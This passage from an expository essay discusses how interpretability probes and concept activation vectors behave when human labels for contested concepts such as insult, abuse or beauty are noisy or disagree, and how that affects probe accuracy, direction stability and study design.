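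A probe can also rely on things that merely accompany the concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a probe for each of 148 objects, such as "horse", and collected photographs that the probe wrongly classified as containing the object. They then trained a second probe for each object, using these false positives as the positive examples. Although none of those examples contained the object, the second probes detected the real object with 74% accuracy over all 148 objects, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The directions of the two probes for the same object had an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet".

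An "insult" probe could similarly learn to detect swearing or arguments about politics. An annotator who doesn't mind swearing would say that many of the comments it flagged aren't insults, while one who does mind might never notice that the probe was detecting swearing.

Some of the variation is sampling noise, which more data reduces. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, kept the positive examples fixed and varied the random negative ones. The variance of the direction was roughly inversely proportional to the number of negatives, so four times as many would halve its typical deviation. But even with many negatives, the direction still depends on the positive examples, and therefore on who labeled those comments as insults.

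Noise is easy to underestimate in small datasets. Reblitz-Richardson tested stability by resampling the same 32 pairs with repeats allowed, and counted a direction as stable if the directions from the resamples had an average cosine above 0.8 with the original. Each resample contains about 63% of the original pairs, so some similarity is guaranteed. For directions computed as differences of averages in a high-dimensional space, pure noise would give an average cosine of about 0.71. An average of 0.8 would correspond to a cosine of only about 0.44 between directions from two entirely new sets of 32 pairs. The exact figures may differ for trained probes, but the test is more lenient than the threshold suggests.

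### A contested concept: implicit abuse

Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) studied an earlier case, abusive language, in which the concept itself was open to dispute. In *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, they asked whether abuse detectors respond to anti-Asian abuse that emerged during the COVID-19 pandemic. They called abuse explicit if a reader could recognise it without knowing about the pandemic, and implicit otherwise, as when someone called the disease "wuhanvirus". They cite earlier research that found low agreement between annotators on implicit abuse.

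They defined the implicit concept twice, using 100 tweets from each of two datasets. They then measured how often a small step in the concept's direction raised a detector's abuse score.

| Detector trained on | Tweets from the East Asian Prejudice dataset | Tweets from COVID-HATE |
|---|---|---|
| East Asian Prejudice | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| General tweets | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.00 | 0.32 |

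With the first set of tweets, the Wikipedia detector appears not to respond to implicit abuse at all. With the second, it appears to respond about a third of the time, but that score varied so much between samples of tweets that it did not differ significantly from the score for random tweets. Differing standards are one possible reason for the gap, since hostility towards East Asian people or institutions was labelled separately from criticism in one dataset, while hate was labelled in the other. Vocabulary is another possible reason, since it also differed between the datasets, and COVID-HATE contained far more profanity.

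Nejadgholi and colleagues first tried linear probes, as Kim and colleagues had done, but the results varied so much with the choice of random comparison texts that they were not reproducible. They switched to averaging the activations of the concept examples, which was more stable. But an average uses no comparison texts, so it includes everything the examples have in common, such as their topic.

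Keeping the vote shares does not ensure that a model uses a concept consistently. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) examined a detector trained on the Civil Comments vote shares. In sentences of the form "They are ...", only negative adjectives raised its insult score. When the sentence named a particular identity group instead of "they", neutral adjectives, and in some cases positive ones, raised some of its scores.

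### What an accurate probe shows

When people disagree about labels, a probe's low accuracy can reflect their disagreement as well as a weakness in the probe. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained probes on people's preferences between chatbot answers. On one dataset, accuracy levelled off at around 60%. Annotators agreed with each other about 63% of the time, and the paper concludes that the probe was close to the limit set by human consistency.

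The ceiling could be higher than 63%. If annotators split in the same proportion on every comparison, a 63% chance that two of them agree means about 75% side with the majority, so a perfect probe would match about 75% of individual labels. The ceiling is 63% only if annotators are unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest. The probe may therefore have been nearly perfect or have missed much of what people agreed on.

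High accuracy shows that the labellers' use of a word can be read from the activations, but not that the model has a single concept of harm or beauty. In the example with two groups, a probe trained on either group's labels predicts those labels with 100% accuracy, though the two probes disagree on half of the comments. A researcher who trained only one probe would have no reason to suspect that the other was possible.

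A probe's accuracy does not show that the model divides texts by the probe's labels. Reblitz-Richardson also grouped the activations of moral sentences without using any labels. The groups hardly matched the moral foundations, scoring at most 0.032 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The activations contained enough information to recover the foundations, but moral foundation was not the main way they differed.

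The obvious experiment is to train a separate probe for each group of annotators on the same corpus and network, then compare the probes' directions. Ryu and Yanaka did something similar for beauty. Their personal heads had a clear advantage for artworks, which suggests that people's directions for beauty differ.

A non-exhaustive search of recent papers found no such experiment for moral or offensive concepts. The closest result comes from *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, which learned a vector for each annotator of hate speech from their demographic traits and labels. When plotted, the vectors for white and non-white annotators formed noticeably distinct regions. But these vectors describe the annotators, so they cannot show whether a language model encodes two notions of hate.

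The groups in such an experiment would have to label the same comments. Suppose activations are spread evenly across 2,048 dimensions and each group labels a different set of 350 comments. Even if the groups had identical standards, directions computed from class averages would have a cosine of only about 0.10. A researcher could mistake that low cosine for a deep moral difference between the groups. The smaller part of DICES avoids this problem because its groups labeled the same conversations, but 350 conversations are few for estimating a direction.

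The researcher would also need to split the annotators at random many times and measure how far apart the resulting directions usually are. If the directions for, say, Black and white annotators were no further apart than those for random halves, pooling their labels would do little harm to the probe. If they were much further apart, and each probe predicted its own group's labels better than the other group's, a single direction called "insult" would misrepresent at least one group.
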